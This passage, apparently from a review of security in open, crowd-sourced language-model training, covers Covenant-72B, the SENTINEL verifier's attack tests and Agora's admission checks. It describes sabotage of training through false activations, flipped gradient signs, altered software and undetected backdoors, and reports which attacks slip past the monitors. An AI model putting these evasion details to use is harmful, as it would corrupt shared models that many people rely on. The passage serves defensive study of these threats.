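In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues reported training Covenant-72B, a model 60 times as large, on about 1.1 trillion tokens, again with Gauntlet and open participation. The organisers kept slightly more participants active than they needed, so that another could step in when one dropped out.

Because the participants' connections were slow, each upload contained only 64 of every 4,096 values. Participants scaled the unsent values down slightly and carried them over to the next round. This probably makes the assigned-text test less precise, since part of each upload comes from text the participant trained on earlier.

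The organisers used the median-based length limit rather than rescaling every upload to length 1, and they did not reduce the combined update to its signs. The size of each step can therefore vary with the lengths of the uploads.

The finished model was broadly competitive with two models of similar size from conventional data centres:

| Test | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 (65 billion) | LLaMA-2 (70 billion) |
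|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| HellaSwag | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |

These results show that strangers can train a good model together. They don't show whether Gauntlet stopped many attacks, because they would look the same if nobody had attacked. It is quite plausible that nobody did, since participants earned tokens by improving the model, and a saboteur would have had to supply at least eight expensive graphics processors and risk losing that income.

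A successful attack, such as planting a backdoor, could also have left the benchmark scores almost unchanged. Even a loss of several points would be hard to explain. Lidin and colleagues think Covenant-72B's lower HellaSwag score comes from differences in training data and methods. That is reasonable, but they have no identical run without strangers to compare it with. The organisers could learn more by secretly entering attackers of their own, then reporting how many the validator caught and how long it took.

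### Checking activations between stages

In both Gauntlet runs, every participant holds the whole model. A single consumer graphics card can't hold a large model, so some other runs divide the layers into stages and give each participant one stage. Each participant receives intermediate results, called activations, from the previous stage, processes them and passes its own results to the next. Gradients later travel back through the stages.

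A participant in the middle of the pipeline can corrupt training by passing on false activations. Comparing parameter uploads may not reveal the source, because the errors spread through every later stage and can make honest participants look malicious.

*SENTINEL*, from the company Pluralis Research, places trusted verifiers between the stages. Each verifier keeps exponential moving averages (β = 0.9) of its stage's activations and of the gradients that travel back. It measures how far each participant's output is from the relevant average in four ways, including the share of values with the opposite sign. The verifier uses recent distances to set the limits on what it accepts. For example, if the middle half of recent distances lies between 0.10 and 0.14, with a median of 0.12, the starting rule allows 1.5 times the width of that range on either side of the median, so the upper limit is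 0.18. The verifier then adjusts the factor of 1.5 to keep false alarms rare.

Five violations lead to a ban, but 100 clean steps in a row cancel one violation. A distance 100 times over the limit leads to an immediate ban. When a verifier flags a participant, it also notifies the verifiers further along, so that they don't flag honest participants for the same error.

The developers tested SENTINEL on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, spread over 128 participants. A quarter of the participants in each attacked stage were malicious, and a quarter of those acted at the same time. The final loss without an attack was 3.82:

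| Attack | Attackers caught | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations replaced with zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations 100 steps old | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Random noise added to activations | 92% | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Gradients 100 steps old | 100% | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Subtle noise in gradients | 79% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Gradients reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| 1% of gradient signs flipped | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

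SENTINEL was very effective against the attacks that would have ruined training. But it caught none of the attackers who flipped 1 per cent of the gradient signs, and their attack raised the loss by 0.17, equivalent to a 19 per cent increase in perplexity. The developers therefore go too far in calling the harm from undetected attacks negligible.

In a harder test, three of every eight participants in the attacked stages were malicious and used a mixture of attacks. SENTINEL had a recall of 92.3 per cent and a precision of 83.7 per cent. If 13 of the 16 stages contained attackers, those figures mean it caught 36 of 39 attackers and wrongly flagged seven of the 65 honest participants in those stages. The final loss was 0.01 above normal, so the false alarms did little damage to the model. With a 4-billion-parameter model, SENTINEL caught 69 per cent of attackers and the loss was 0.05 above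 normal.

SENTINEL's developers also tested it against attackers who know the method, keep a matching running average and drift slowly away from it. SENTINEL caught all of them, because honest participants still determined most of the verifier's average. Coordinated attacks were harder to handle, and false alarms increased considerably once more than 60 per cent of attackers acted together.

SENTINEL requires a good deal of trust. Only honest participants take part in the first 1,000 steps, the operator runs the first layer and the last two, and the verifiers must be honest throughout. The honest start resembles GShield's safe rounds, but it is more realistic here because the operator can start training on its own machines before opening the run.

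SENTINEL's developers price a verifier at $0.154 per hour and a participant's machine at $1.212, so 32 verifiers for 128 participants would add about 3 per cent to the cost of a run. In their comparison, having a second participant repeat each calculation would catch every attacker but halve the training speed, from SENTINEL's 12,966 tokens per second to 6,483. The second figure is exactly half the first and comes from a conceptual comparison, so it doesn't show how much SENTINEL's checks slow training.

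The largest distributed test used 128 cloud machines, but the developers controlled all of them and scripted the attacks. When the attacks targeted both activations and gradients, SENTINEL caught two-thirds of the attackers and flagged no honest participants.

### Agora and screening at the door

In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe an open run that Pluralis organised from 14 May to 23 June 2026. They trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens with the help of 330 outside machines, most of which had consumer graphics cards. They prefer to screen machines at entry rather than remove them later, so that any disruption stays outside the training network.

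In Pluralis's system, a central service checks that each machine has enough memory, has a fast enough connection, and runs an unmodified copy of the official software. Machines that pass receive a signed credential that expires after a short time. Other participants refuse connections from machines without a valid credential, and Pluralis can shut out a participant by not renewing theirs.

Pluralis also kept the most sensitive jobs for itself. It ran the first and last stages and kept four of its own machines in every stage in between. It admitted no outsiders for the first 5,000 steps. Machines in the same stage regularly averaged some of their parameters, and only Pluralis machines calculated those averages.

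A newcomer with an outdated copy of the model receives updates for 400 steps, then processes text for 100 steps, before its parameters count towards the average. This wait is meant to keep outdated parameters out, but it also delays an attacker who returns under a new account.

These measures depend heavily on the software check. The averages weight each participant by the number of examples they have processed, and someone with altered software could misreport that number or send arbitrary parameters. One such participant can in principle dictate an average, as the linear-rule proof shows. Owners can often alter a program on their own machine, even after admission, unless tamper-resistant hardware confirms what is running.

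The machines that route text through the stages retry failed requests and temporarily ban participants who fail to process a batch. This helps with crashes but doesn't catch a participant who promptly returns false activations. SENTINEL was built for such routing machines, so an operator could combine its tests with Agora's admission checks.

Avraham and colleagues report that the training loss stayed close to that of a centralised reference run, despite 669 joins and 607 departures. This is strong evidence that the system copes with unreliable machines but, as with Covenant-72B, it does not show whether anyone tried to sabotage the model.

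### What outsiders could verify

The people who built these systems wrote all four accounts, so their claims about security need outside confirmation. Gauntlet makes this easier than usual because participants publish the keys needed to read their uploads, and the cloud storage records when each upload arrives. As long as the files remain available, an outsider with enough hardware could repeat the loss tests and see whether the validator chose the right uploads. This would be useful because in the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the list of top participants came only from the validator with the most tokens at stake.

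Agora is harder to check after a run because its participants discard activations once they pass them on. An outsider would have to monitor the exchanges during the run or rely on the operator's records.
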